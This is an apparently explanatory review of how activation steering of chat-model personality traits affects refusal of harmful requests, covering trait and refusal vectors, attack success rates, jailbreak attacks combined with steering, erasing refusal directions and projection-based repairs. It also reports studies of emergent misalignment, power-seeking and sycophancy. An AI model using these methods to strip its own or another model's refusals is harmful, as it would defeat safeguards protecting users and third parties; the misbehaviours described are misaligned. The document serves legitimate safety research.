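# Changing a language model's personality by steering while keeping it safe

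## Trait vectors, refusal and the meaning of a safety guarantee

Chat models have something like a personality, a recognisable tendency to be warm or curt, agreeable or candid. Developers instil most of it in training, and users can adjust it with instructions in the prompt. Activation steering can also change it, by adding a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state while the model computes an answer. This makes the answer more cheerful, for example, or more deferential. It requires no retraining, and an operator can turn the effect up, down or off between requests.

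A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends on the same internal state that trait vectors change, so a vector meant only to make the model more cheerful can also weaken its refusals. Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this. Comparing them requires a little geometry, an agreed set of measurements, and care with the word "guarantee", because the proposals support quite different claims.

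### Making a trait vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so a change at one layer carries into all later ones. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta has published, the vector has 4,096 entries.

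Many traits correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space. A recipe that many later papers reuse comes from Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, whose *Persona Vectors* (2025) starts from nothing more than a trait's name and a description in plain language. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, followed it for seven traits. For sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them regardless of the facts) their version runs like this:

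1. Write five instructions that tell the model to agree with users and say what they want to hear, and five that ask for candour.
2. Put the same 20 questions to the model under both sets of instructions.
3. Have a second model, the judge, grade each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it shows the intended disposition and for coherence. Discard answers that score below 50 on either.
4. Run the model over the remaining answers, record the residual stream at every layer, and average it over the tokens of each answer.
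5. At each layer ℓ, subtract the mean for the candid answers from the mean for the sycophantic ones:

v_ℓ = mean(h_ℓ, sycophantic answers) − mean(h_ℓ, candid answers)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and v_ℓ is the trait vector. The subtraction cancels what the two sets of answers share, such as the topics of the questions, and keeps their average differences, which may include more than the trait. If the sycophantic answers are also more compliant, the vector will include compliance too.

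The recipe yields one vector per layer, so the experimenter has to pick a layer. Wu and Henriksson picked one near the middle of each model because earlier work had found middle layers the most effective. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) instead describes steering at each candidate layer in turn and keeping the one with the highest trait score among those where coherence stays at 50 or above. Neither method of choosing a layer includes a measure of refusal.

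Steering itself is one line of arithmetic. At the chosen layer, the program replaces h with

h + αv

where α, the coefficient, sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards the trait and a negative α away from it, though the two are not mirror images. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, and had the steered model play simple economic games. Asked to split $100 with a stranger, it gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at a coefficient of 3. Negative coefficients had weaker and more erratic effects, and below −2 the model became more generous again.

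Coefficients do not transfer well between models either. Wu and Henriksson used a coefficient of 2 throughout, without rescaling the vectors. Steering towards the seven traits shifted the quality of short exam answers by an average of 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but only 0.021 in the 32-billion one. Because a coefficient's effect depends on the setup, two methods compared at the same coefficient may produce quite different amounts of the trait.

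Much of the safety evidence uses an older variant, contrastive activation addition. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used it in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* to build vectors from multiple-choice questions. They ran the model on each question twice, once with the answer letter that fits the trait and once with the opposite answer letter, and averaged the differences between the two runs' residual stream activations at that letter. The vector is still applied with the same update, h + αv.

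### Refusal as a direction

The same kind of subtraction finds a direction for refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted the mean activation over harmless instructions from the mean over harmful ones in each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the resulting direction to the residual stream made the models refuse harmless requests, and erasing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. These interventions show that the direction affects refusal and isn't only correlated with it.

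The cosine similarity between a trait vector v and the refusal direction r, where r has length 1, is v·r / ‖v‖. It ranges from 1 when the two point in the same direction, through 0 when they are at right angles, to −1 when they point in opposite directions. The projection of v onto r, (v·r)r, is the part of v that lies along r. Subtracting it from v leaves a vector at right angles to r.

Two dimensions are enough to see this. Let r = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (3, −4), which has length 5.

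- The dot product is 3 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −1.4, so the cosine is −1.4 / 5 = −0.28. The trait vector points somewhat against refusal.
- The projection is −1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.84, −1.12).
- Subtracting it gives (3.84, −2.88), of length 4.8. Its dot product with r is zero. Rescaled to the original length, it becomes (4, −3).

The activation h = (1, 2) has a component of 2.2 along r. Adding v once gives (4, −2) and lowers that component to 0.8. Adding v with a coefficient of 2 gives (7, −6) and a component of −0.6, so a modest negative cosine between v and r is enough to reverse the sign. Adding the corrected vector (4, −3) to h instead gives (5, −1) and leaves the component at 2.2.

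*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports cosines of this size between a persona vector and the refusal direction, −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. Comparisons with a random vector stayed within 0.05 of zero, as expected, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in size. The sign of the cosine does not follow from how benign a trait sounds. In one model covered by *Persona Non Grata* (2026), the vector for conscientiousness pointed away from refusal the most of the "big five" personality traits, and only the vector for neuroticism pointed towards it.

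The single direction is a simplification, though. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from refusing hate speech to not answering questions that are too vague. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they are related but far from identical. Yet adding any one of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Removal had less uniform effects. When the safety direction was erased, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

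*Minionese* (2026) reviews two further complications. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. A trait vector at right angles to r may therefore still interfere with refusal by acting along one of these other directions.

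### Five quantities to watch

| Quantity | What it records | Aim under steering |
|---|---|---|
| Trait score | How strongly the answers show the trait, usually a judge's grade from 0 to 100 | Reach a chosen value |
| Attack success rate | Share of harmful test requests that get an unsafe answer | Stay near the unsteered model or below it |
| False refusal rate | Share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses | Stay near the unsteered model |
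| Coherence | Whether the answers are fluent and make sense, usually graded from 0 to 100 | Stay near the unsteered model |
| General capability | Accuracy on a test such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Stay near the unsteered model |

The task is to reach a given trait score while keeping the other four quantities near their values in the unsteered model. The comparison with the unsteered model matters because that model is not perfectly safe either. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) measured an average attack success rate of 24.5% for unsteered Qwen2.5-7B under their set of attacks, against 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. They require the steered model to refuse harmful requests at a rate at least comparable to the unsteered model's, keep false refusals close to the unsteered model's, and behave much as it did under the original steering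 vector. They do not include coherence or capability in these requirements.

None of the five can replace another. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the false refusal rate has to be reported too. A model that produces gibberish also gives an attacker no usable help, so a low attack success rate can mean that the model is damaged. To account for this, Li, Fastowski and colleagues let their judge label an answer "non-comprehensible" as well as safe or jailbroken. Such damage can occur at high coefficients, where Sun and Zhang saw their steered model contradict its own stated reasoning and occasionally switch between English and Chinese.

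Capability tests are a poor substitute for safety tests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added trait vectors during fine-tuning and tracked MMLU alongside three safety benchmarks. As they raised the coefficient of a sycophancy vector on Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU hardly moved, but compliance with unsafe prompts from the XSTest benchmark rose from 42% to 59%. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, attack success was 48% at the start and end, while the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, an improvement. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise. Still, the benchmarks moved in different directions, which is a good reason to check which benchmark was used for any attack success rate.

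Trait scores can also mislead, because a judge grades what the model writes, which may not match what it does. In one of Sun and Zhang's games, the model has previously cost another player $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. As the steering coefficient rose from 0 to 5, the judge's altruism ratings tripled, but the compensation rose by only half. In some games, a forgiveness vector made the model sound more forgiving but act less forgivingly. The judge's grade may be all that matters for a chatbot's tone, but it isn't enough for a model that makes decisions.

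### Three kinds of guarantee

A paper may report that steering "preserves safety" on the strength of a measurement, a statistical bound or a theorem.

A measured guarantee is a result on a test set. For example, a model steered with a particular vector and coefficient might give unsafe answers to 4 of 100 harmful requests. Nearly all the evidence on steering has this form. It is direct, and anyone with the weights can check it, but strictly speaking it covers only the requests tested.

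A statistical guarantee extends the result to new requests, provided that they come from the same distribution as the test requests. *IntroConformal* (2026), which concerns false claims by models that read images, uses a standard tool for this, Hoeffding's inequality. If n independently drawn requests give a failure rate R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate lies below

R + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

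For 4 failures in 100 requests and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), Hoeffding's bound on the failure rate is 4% + 12%, or about 16%. An exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound of about 9%. With 1,000 requests and the same observed failure rate, Hoeffding's bound falls to about 8%.

Choosing the best of several settings on the same data weakens the claim. Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested seven coefficients, including zero. The simplest way to cover all seven at once with 100 requests is to divide δ by seven, which raises the 16% to about 20%. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) describes a related method that bounds the expected loss on the next request rather than giving a high-probability bound. It requires the calibration data and the new request to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

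Neither of those two papers is about steering vectors. Their arithmetic would still apply, but their sampling assumption is harder to justify. An attacker searches for requests that work, and those don't come from the distribution the developer sampled. A curated benchmark isn't a random sample of what users send, either.

A formal guarantee is a theorem that a property holds under certain assumptions. The clearest example is *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which trains a classifier b on activations from safe and unsafe answers, defines the safe region as the activations h where b(h) ≥ 0, and corrects the residual stream whenever it leaves that region. A theorem from control theory shows that a system that starts inside such a region and follows the correction rule stays inside it. The assumptions include that b is smooth and that activations change in a well-behaved way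 from one token to the next. The theorem covers only the region the classifier defines, and Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees are conditional on the learned boundary capturing the intended safety property. That condition has to be checked empirically on a test set.

Writing limits into an optimisation problem does not by itself formally guarantee that the solution will obey them. Li and Kasneci set explicit limits on false refusals and on lost steering effect, but their problem is nonconvex, and they say their procedure does not guarantee that the solution meets the limits exactly. When they checked, the limits held approximately, which is a reasonable guarantee based on measurement rather than proof.

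### Refusing harmful requests and being aligned

All of these claims are usually about refusal, but alignment also covers how a model behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful, including whether it flatters, deceives, or seeks power it doesn't need. Li and Kasneci's experiments show the gap, because one of the behaviours they steer towards is power-seeking. Their method aims to restore refusal while deliberately preserving the power-seeking. If it succeeded completely, the model would refuse harmful requests as reliably as before and seek power when it had the chance, yet all five quantities could look fine.

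A model that nobody has steered can also have one of these properties without the other. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. Yet models trained this way typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a refusal benchmark would have passed them. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without showing the broad misalignment.

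Refusal is still linked to the rest of a model's behavior. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) treats refusal as one of nine safety perspectives and measures how steering one affects the others. Suppressing refusal made models more sycophantic and more likely to keep users talking for longer than necessary. Judgments on simple moral dilemmas got much worse in Llama-3.1-8B but barely worsened in Qwen2.5-7B. Because two models of similar size can differ this much, an attack success rate is weak evidence about flattery or moral judgment in a particular steered model, and a developer who cares about those has to test for them directly.

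## How much safety is lost when a trait vector is added

Adding a trait vector can leave a model's refusals intact or remove most of them. *Persona Non Grata* reports both outcomes for the same set of personalities. Under steering, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 61.8% of harmful requests on average, up from 3.3% with a neutral prompt and no steering. Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers to 3.5%, down from 4.3%.

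### The same personality by prompt and by vector

The study covers 25 profiles described by the big five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Ten profiles set one trait high or low and keep the others moderate. Ten more combine traits, four imitate dark personality types such as narcissism and psychopathy, and one is neutral.

The researchers gave each profile to the models by prompt and by vector. The prompt described someone in about 50 words, for example as organised, thorough, sympathetic and kind. For steering, they made one vector per trait from 200 pairs of sentences, scaled it to length 1 and added it at eight layers with a coefficient of 1. They reversed the vector's sign for a low trait and added several vectors for a profile with several traits. Each model then answered about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, including medical advice,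 fraud and violence. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled the answers safe or unsafe.

These are the attack success rates, averaged over the 24 profiles other than the neutral one:

| Model | Neutral prompt, no steering | Personality by prompt | Personality by steering | Lowest and highest steered profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 61.8% | 8.7% to 81.8% |
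| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 10.8% | 9.5% to 11.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% to 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 3.5% | 1.5% to 5.2% |

Steering was by far the more dangerous method on Llama, and prompting was on the other three models, so a developer who tests only one of the two can miss a model's main weakness. Under prompting, the profiles came out in a similar order on every model, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. Careless, cold and manipulative characters tended to be the worst. It would be natural to assume that a kind and careful character is safe however the developer produces it. On Llama that is badly wrong:

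| Profile on Llama-3.1-8B | By prompt | By steering |
|---|---|---|
| High conscientiousness and agreeableness | 3.7% | 81.8% |
| High openness | 10.5% | 81.0% |
| High conscientiousness | 5.4% | 77.2% |
| High agreeableness | 2.7% | 72.3% |
| Composite of the dark types | 31.3% | 66.2% |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| High neuroticism | 31.3% | 8.7% |

A prompt asking for a conscientious and agreeable character left Llama almost as safe as the neutral prompt did, but steering with the vectors for the same character produced the highest attack success rate of all 24 profiles. The contrast appeared in all eight areas, with steered rates from 54% on requests about manipulation to 100% on requests about violence. These unsafe answers were coherent, organised and on topic. Some of the dark composite's answers were garbled, and Llama Guard often labelled them unsafe because they contained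 fragments of harmful content. The composite's 66.2% attack success rate therefore partly reflects a damaged model.

The individual reversals don't firmly establish a general rule. Across all 24 profiles on Llama, the rank correlation between danger under prompting and danger under steering was −0.37 (p = 0.074). On Gemma, it was slightly positive.

### Is the vector just a stronger dose?

To check whether steering produces more personality than a prompt does, the researchers had Llama answer 50 everyday requests under prompts and under steering at five coefficients. Another model rated the answers on each trait from −2 to 2. Across three profiles taken together, steering came closest to the prompts at a coefficient of 1, the value the researchers had already used.

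At that matched strength, attacks on the conscientious and agreeable profile succeeded 3.8% of the time with prompting and 81.8% with steering. For the careless profile, the rate was lower with steering (29.5%) than with prompting (41.4%). If steering had only expressed the same personality more strongly, it would have made the careless profile more dangerous too, so a large mismatch in strength can't explain the results. The match was imperfect, though, because the two methods still differed by 0.41 points on the rating scale for the conscientious and agreeable profile. A coefficient of 0.75 would have brought them slightly closer.

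The researchers also varied the steering coefficient from 0.25 to 2 for five of the profiles. Average attack success rose from 11.3% to 70.2%, and the conscientious and agreeable profile was never safer than the careless one. At 0.25, steering was less dangerous than prompting on average, but the order of the profiles was already nearly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.9. The reversal therefore doesn't appear only when the steering is too strong.

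Five profiles are few for a claim about rankings. *Persona Non Grata* reports a p-value of 0.037 for the rank correlation of −0.9, which matches a standard approximation that works poorly for so few items. The exact p-value, calculated from all 120 possible orderings, is 0.083. The evidence for the conscientious and agreeable profile itself is much stronger because it rests on hundreds of requests.

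### Models that seem unaffected

On Gemma-3-27B, all 24 steered profiles landed within about a percentage point of the neutral attack success rate. *Persona Non Grata* interprets this as a sign that Gemma's safety training withstands steering. The vectors may also have had little effect on the model. A vector of length 1 is a smaller push in a model with larger activations, and the researchers matched steering to prompting only on Llama. Without a trait score, we can't tell which explanation is right.

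Qwen3.5-9B's steered mean of 9.4% is misleading because some profiles scored much higher. The conscientious, outgoing and disagreeable profile reached 44.5% when steered, against 10.0% when prompted. The conscientious and agreeable profile reached 23.5%, against 7.5% when prompted. A weaker version of the reversal on Llama therefore appears here, with a different profile scoring highest.

Two 32-billion-parameter models that write out their reasoning before answering, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, also had very different results when the researchers tested ten profiles on them at a coefficient of 4. QwQ averaged 9.3%, with little variation between profiles. DeepSeek's model ranged from 5.6% to 60.0%, and the conscientious and agreeable profile was again the worst. Even its neutral profile was at 28.8%, above the 21.7% average for the others. The researchers blame the high coefficient,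 which is puzzling because the neutral profile has no high or low traits for the coefficient to multiply.

A smaller check on DeepSeek's model, covering four of the eight areas at a coefficient of 1, gave 51.2% for the conscientious and agreeable profile and 33.8% for the careless one. At a coefficient of 4, across all eight areas, the figure for the careless profile fell to 9.4%. Stronger steering is therefore not always more dangerous, perhaps because very strong steering breaks the answers.

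In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the trait and the safety loss together. They used the method of Chen, Arditi and colleagues to make ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and added each at a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B with a coefficient of 1. The carelessness score rose from 2.8 to 83.8 out of 100, but the self-interest score rose only from 7.7 to 12.6, and doubling the coefficient brought it no higher than 20.8. Dependability and calm barely changed because they started at 93.5 and 96.1.

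The safety effects were small. The unsteered model gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The ten vectors changed that by between −4.8 and +4.5 points:

| Vector on Qwen2.5-7B | Change in trait score | Change in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Inventive | +25.1 | +4.5 |
| Careless | +81.0 | +3.8 |
| Outgoing | +39.6 | +1.2 |
| Self-interested | +4.9 | +0.6 |
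| Dependable | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Compassionate | +5.1 | −1.2 |
| Nervous | +32.6 | −4.2 |
| Consistent (prefers routine) | +18.1 | −4.8 |

Vectors that barely changed their trait had little effect on safety. Among the rest, the size of the trait change only weakly predicts the safety change, and does not predict its direction. Feng and colleagues give no error bars for these figures. If they used all 520 of AdvBench's requests, sampling error on a rate near 25% is almost 4 percentage points either way, so even the largest changes may be partly noise.

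They suggest that the self-interested trait resisted steering because safety training opposes it, and that this resistance also protects refusal. Their own results on Llama-3-8B suggest that this does not hold generally. With different questions and a different judge, the vector for the same end of the agreeableness scale scored 4.75 out of 5 for antagonism. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) also reports that behaviours which are ordinary persona directions in one model act as safety-sensitive policies in another. Developers therefore cannot assume that a trait that resists steering in one model will resist it in another.

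### Plain requests and attacks

None of the harmful requests in the results so far included an attempt to get past the model's refusals. The losses can be much larger when they do. Li and colleagues tested nine vectors made from multiple-choice questions, for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and survival instinct, on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, first as written and then under two simple published attacks that add fixed wording to the request.

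On the requests as written, steering usually changed attack success by less than 15 points, and the average change was between 1.5 and 4.2 points depending on the model. Among the exceptions, a vector for self-awareness raised attack success on Qwen2.5-14B from 4% to 42%. Under attack, the changes ranged from a 50-point decrease to a 57-point increase, and increases of more than 30 points were frequent for some behaviours.

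For Qwen2.5-14B, the average change was 3.3 points on plain requests and 20.6 under one of the attacks. In one example, the model refused to help with counterfeiting money when it was only steered towards sycophancy or only attacked, but it complied when steering was combined with either attack. A developer who tested the steered model only on plain requests would have missed this.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible. Within the Qwen2.5 family, this is broadly true under attack, where the 3-billion-parameter model changed by an average of 1.4 points and the 14-billion one by 20.6, although the larger 32-billion model changed by only 12.7. On plain requests, size made no clear difference.

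Even a vector for an unobjectionable trait can have these effects. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, took the position of a developer who wants a more useful product and has only harmless data. They made one vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with one response opening that complies and one that refuses. They made another from 400 prompts with and without a request to answer in JSON, a format for structured data. Both vectors had the intended effect. The compliance vector cut Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from Llama-2-7B from 61% to 74%.

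The compliance and JSON vectors both made the models less safe. On 400 plain requests from HarmBench, the compliance vector raised attack success on Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised it on Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%. An automated attack that keeps rewriting the request already succeeded 77% of the time against unsteered Llama-2-7B, and the rate rose to 95% with the compliance vector and about 89% with the JSON vector. The compliance vector also raised the success rates of two other attacks by 10 and 14 percentage points, but on only 50 requests, so the gains were five and seven extra successes.

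The compliance result is less surprising than the JSON result, because a vector that contrasts complying with refusing is close to a vector against refusal. Xiong and colleagues also chose the compliance vector's coefficient partly by looking for a low refusal rate on 100 harmful questions, which a developer with only harmless data could not have done. The JSON vector doesn't have this problem, because their program computed its strength automatically. A request for structured data also has no obvious connection with harm.

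The researchers attribute the loss of safety to a change in how answers begin. They compared the probabilities that the steered and unsteered models assigned to each next token, and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. A model that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse. If steering makes it more likely to open with "Sure", or with the bracket that starts a JSON object, it will tend to continue the answer it has started. The measurements fit this account, although the researchers did not test it by forcing the steered model to start with a refusal. They summarise earlier work by Korznikov and colleagues, *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025), as showing that even random directions can break a model's safety.

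Xiong and colleagues also tried replacing half of the harmless instructions in the data with harmful ones. They paired the harmful instructions only with refusals and the harmless ones only with compliant openings. On Llama-3-8B, attack success on plain requests was 5% with the resulting vector, 36% with the compliance vector in the same comparison, and 4% without steering. Under the rewriting attack, the rates were 76%, 93% and 73%. The new vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 1%, but the starting rate was too low to show how much of the intended benefit it kept.

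### Reversing the sign

Li and colleagues found that when adding a vector makes a model less safe, subtracting it tends to make the model safer. Vectors for sycophancy and self-awareness generally raised attack success when added and lowered it when subtracted, while vectors for opposing LGBTQ rights and for coordinating with other AI systems did the reverse. The researchers link the pattern to each vector's angle with the refusal direction. On the Qwen models, however, the vector against LGBTQ rights also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

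*Persona Non Grata* found a different pattern on Llama-3.1-8B, where steering toward either end of every trait raised attack success above the neutral 3.3%. High conscientiousness gave 77.2% and low conscientiousness 29.5%, although the two vectors differ only in sign. The high and low figures were 81.0% and 40.7% for openness, and 48.0% and 62.5% for extraversion. The neutral rate was so close to zero that it had little room to fall, but that doesn't explain why it rose in both directions. One possible reason is that adding a vector at eight layers disrupts refusal to some extent whatever the vector's direction. The study didn't test random vectors of the same length, which would show how much of the rise is due to the trait.

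### Why the figures cannot be ranked against each other

The highest steered rates on plain requests in the three studies are 81.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, 38.5% for Llama-3-8B and 29.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. These rates can't be used to rank the models or vectors, because the choice of judge alone can change the results. Xiong and colleagues used two classifiers to measure how often Llama-3-8B refused harmful questions from the SorryBench benchmark. Adding the compliance vector lowered the refusal rate from 25% to 11% with one classifier, a loss of 14 points, and from 86% to 30% with the other, a loss of 56 points.

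Studies also differ in how they treat incomprehensible answers. Li and colleagues exclude them from the calculation, while in *Persona Non Grata* Llama Guard labeled some such answers unsafe.

Coefficients aren't comparable across papers either. A coefficient of 1 means adding a vector of length 1 at each of eight layers in *Persona Non Grata*, but a single vector at its original length in *PERSONA*. Xiong and colleagues added their compliance vector at nine layers with a coefficient of 1.3. Tang and colleagues cite earlier findings that the effects of steering also vary substantially with the layer and token position, and are sensitive to the prompt. The papers also use different harmful requests and have different starting rates, from zero to about a quarter.

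The direction of a change is somewhat easier to compare than its size. Steering towards openness raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and generally did so in Li and colleagues' models. Steering towards neuroticism was the least harmful choice on Llama-3.1-8B and lowered the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B.

The effect of steering conscientiousness varied by model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the conscientious vector reduced safety far more than the careless one. On Qwen2.5-7B, the careless vector raised attack success by 3.8 points and the conscientious one barely changed it, while on Gemma-3-27B neither had a noticeable effect. Because the loss depends on the combination of model, trait and direction, a developer has to measure each combination at the strength they intend to use. Five traits in both directions on four models make 40 combinations, and mixing traits or changing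 the strength adds more.

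## Removing the refusal direction from a trait vector

Researchers have tried to restore refusals by subtracting the part of a trait vector that points against the refusal direction, but this removes only a small part of the problem. If the vector weakens refusal because of that part, subtracting it should restore the refusals and keep most of the trait. Such a repair would be useful because it takes only a little arithmetic, while testing every combination of model, trait and strength is slow.

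### The repair

The repair takes the overlap v·r between a trait vector and the refusal direction, subtracts the projection (v·r)r, and rescales what is left to the old length:

v* = v⊥ × ‖v‖ / ‖v⊥‖, where v⊥ = v − (v·r)r

The program then adds αv* to the residual stream instead of αv. Li and colleagues use v⊥ without rescaling it, while Li and Kasneci include the rescaling in their general formula.

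Suppose the trait vector is v = (4, −3) and the refusal direction is r = (0, 1). Their overlap is −3, and subtracting (0, −3) from v leaves (4, 0). Rescaling this to v's original length of 5 gives (5, 0), which no longer pushes against r. But if (−1, 0) also supports refusal, rescaling has increased the push against that direction from 4 to 5.

Rescaling does much less damage in real models. It multiplies what is left of v by 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between v and r. This factor is 1.25 in the example, where c is −0.6, but only about 1.02 when c is −0.18. The repair also leaves the push against (−1, 0) in place, which is a bigger problem.

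The repair is different from erasing the refusal direction from the model's activations, which stops the model from refusing. Here only the trait vector changes, so the activation h keeps its own component along r:

r·(h + αv*) = r·h

This equation holds for every request and every coefficient, but it guarantees only that the component along r stays the same at one layer. Whether the model refuses depends on what the later layers do with the whole activation. Llama and Qwen models, for example, rescale a copy of the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it. If h = (1, 2), adding (5, 0) gives (6, 2). The component along r is still 2, but it falls from 0.89 to 0.32 of the activation's length. The fall is much smaller when the added vector is short compared with h.

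### Does the overlap predict the harm?

Li and colleagues compared two numbers for each of their nine vectors: its cosine with the refusal direction, and how fast attack success rises as the coefficient goes from −1.5 to 1.5. If the geometric account is right, vectors that point against refusal should have the steepest rise, and the correlation should be strongly negative. In 17 of 18 cases it was:

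| Requests | Correlation in the five larger models | Correlation in Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.78 to −0.96 | −0.82 |
| Prefix-injection attack | −0.92 to −0.95 | +0.15 |
| Refusal-suppression attack | −0.80 to −0.99 | −0.94 |

The exception isn't very troubling. Steering hardly changed Qwen2.5-3B's attack success rate under that attack, so there was little to predict.

Li and colleagues also found that the same difference in cosine went with a larger difference in safety in larger models. Under prefix injection, the regression slope steepened from −37 for Llama-2-7B to −193 for Qwen2.5-32B, but on plain requests there was no clear trend with size. They conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this alignment. However, cosine ignores a vector's length, and a longer vector with the same cosine changes the activations more. Li and Kasneci halved their training coefficient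 for Qwen2.5-14B because its activations are larger at the layer they steered, so vector length may account for part of the trend under prefix injection.

The results for personality traits on Llama-3.1-8B fit the account less well. *Persona Non Grata* lists each trait vector's cosine with the refusal direction at 17 layers. Averaged over the eight layers where the researchers steered, the cosines are −0.17 for conscientiousness, −0.16 for agreeableness, −0.12 for openness, −0.06 for extraversion and +0.07 for neuroticism. On average, conscientiousness opposes refusal only slightly more than agreeableness does, and at the first five of those layers it opposes refusal less.

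Ranking the vectors by these cosines roughly matches ranking them by attack success. Across the high and low forms of each trait, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.76 between cosine and attack success. However, the best-fitting line predicts an attack success rate of 53% at a cosine of zero, whereas the neutral prompt without steering gave 3.3%. On that line, removing the overlap from the conscientiousness vector would lower its attack success rate from about 75% to 53%, which is still far too high. This is a rough extrapolation from ten points, but there is more direct evidence in the low-conscientiousness vector, which raised attack success to 29.5% even though it points towards refusal.

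The researchers call their geometric account partial and specific to Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the five cosines had the same sign on Qwen3.5-9B as on Llama, but the careless vector gave a higher attack success rate on Qwen (7.5%) than the conscientious one (3.5%), the reverse of the order expected from the signs.

### How much of the harm the repair removes

A strong correlation doesn't prove that the overlap causes the harm, so Li and colleagues subtracted the overlap from their vectors and repeated the tests. Across all behaviours and coefficients, this reduced the average size of the change in attack success by 15 to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in Qwen2.5-3B. For Qwen2.5-14B under prefix injection, the average fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

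This measure counts increases and decreases alike. When a vector points towards refusal, the subtraction makes the steered model refuse less, so a smaller average change doesn't always mean a safer model. Li and Kasneci report attack success directly, and the repair did little there either. On Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the average attack success rate only from 35.0% to 33.6%, compared with 24.5% without steering.

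The cosine with r explains at least 85% of the variation between vectors in the larger models under prefix injection, but removing the overlap removes only about a fifth of the effect. These results are compatible because the cosine can predict which vectors do more harm even if the component along r causes little of that harm. This would happen if vectors that oppose r also tend to oppose other directions that support refusal.

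Li and colleagues suggest this explanation and a second one, that later layers can turn a repaired vector into a push along r even if it has no component along r where it enters the model. Research on the geometry of refusal offers some support for both.

### One direction is enough, but there are several

The standard refusal direction is a difference between two averages. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used optimisation to search for refusal directions. Adding such a direction should make a model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it should make the model answer harmful requests while barely changing its answers to harmless ones. They then extended the search to cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few mutually perpendicular basis directions in which no weight is negative.

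In every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, researchers found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal. When they sampled 256 directions from each cone, the weakest were much less effective in cones with more dimensions, especially in the smaller models.

They also found a direction that controls refusal and is exactly perpendicular to the standard one. This matches the two-dimensional example, where subtracting everything along (0, 1) leaves (−1, 0) unchanged.

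Directions at right angles also do not stay separate as the model runs. The researchers erased one of the two directions and measured how strongly the activations for 128 harmful requests still aligned with the other. Erasing either direction weakened this alignment in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B. This makes the second explanation from Li and colleagues plausible, although erasing a direction from the activations differs from adding a trait vector.

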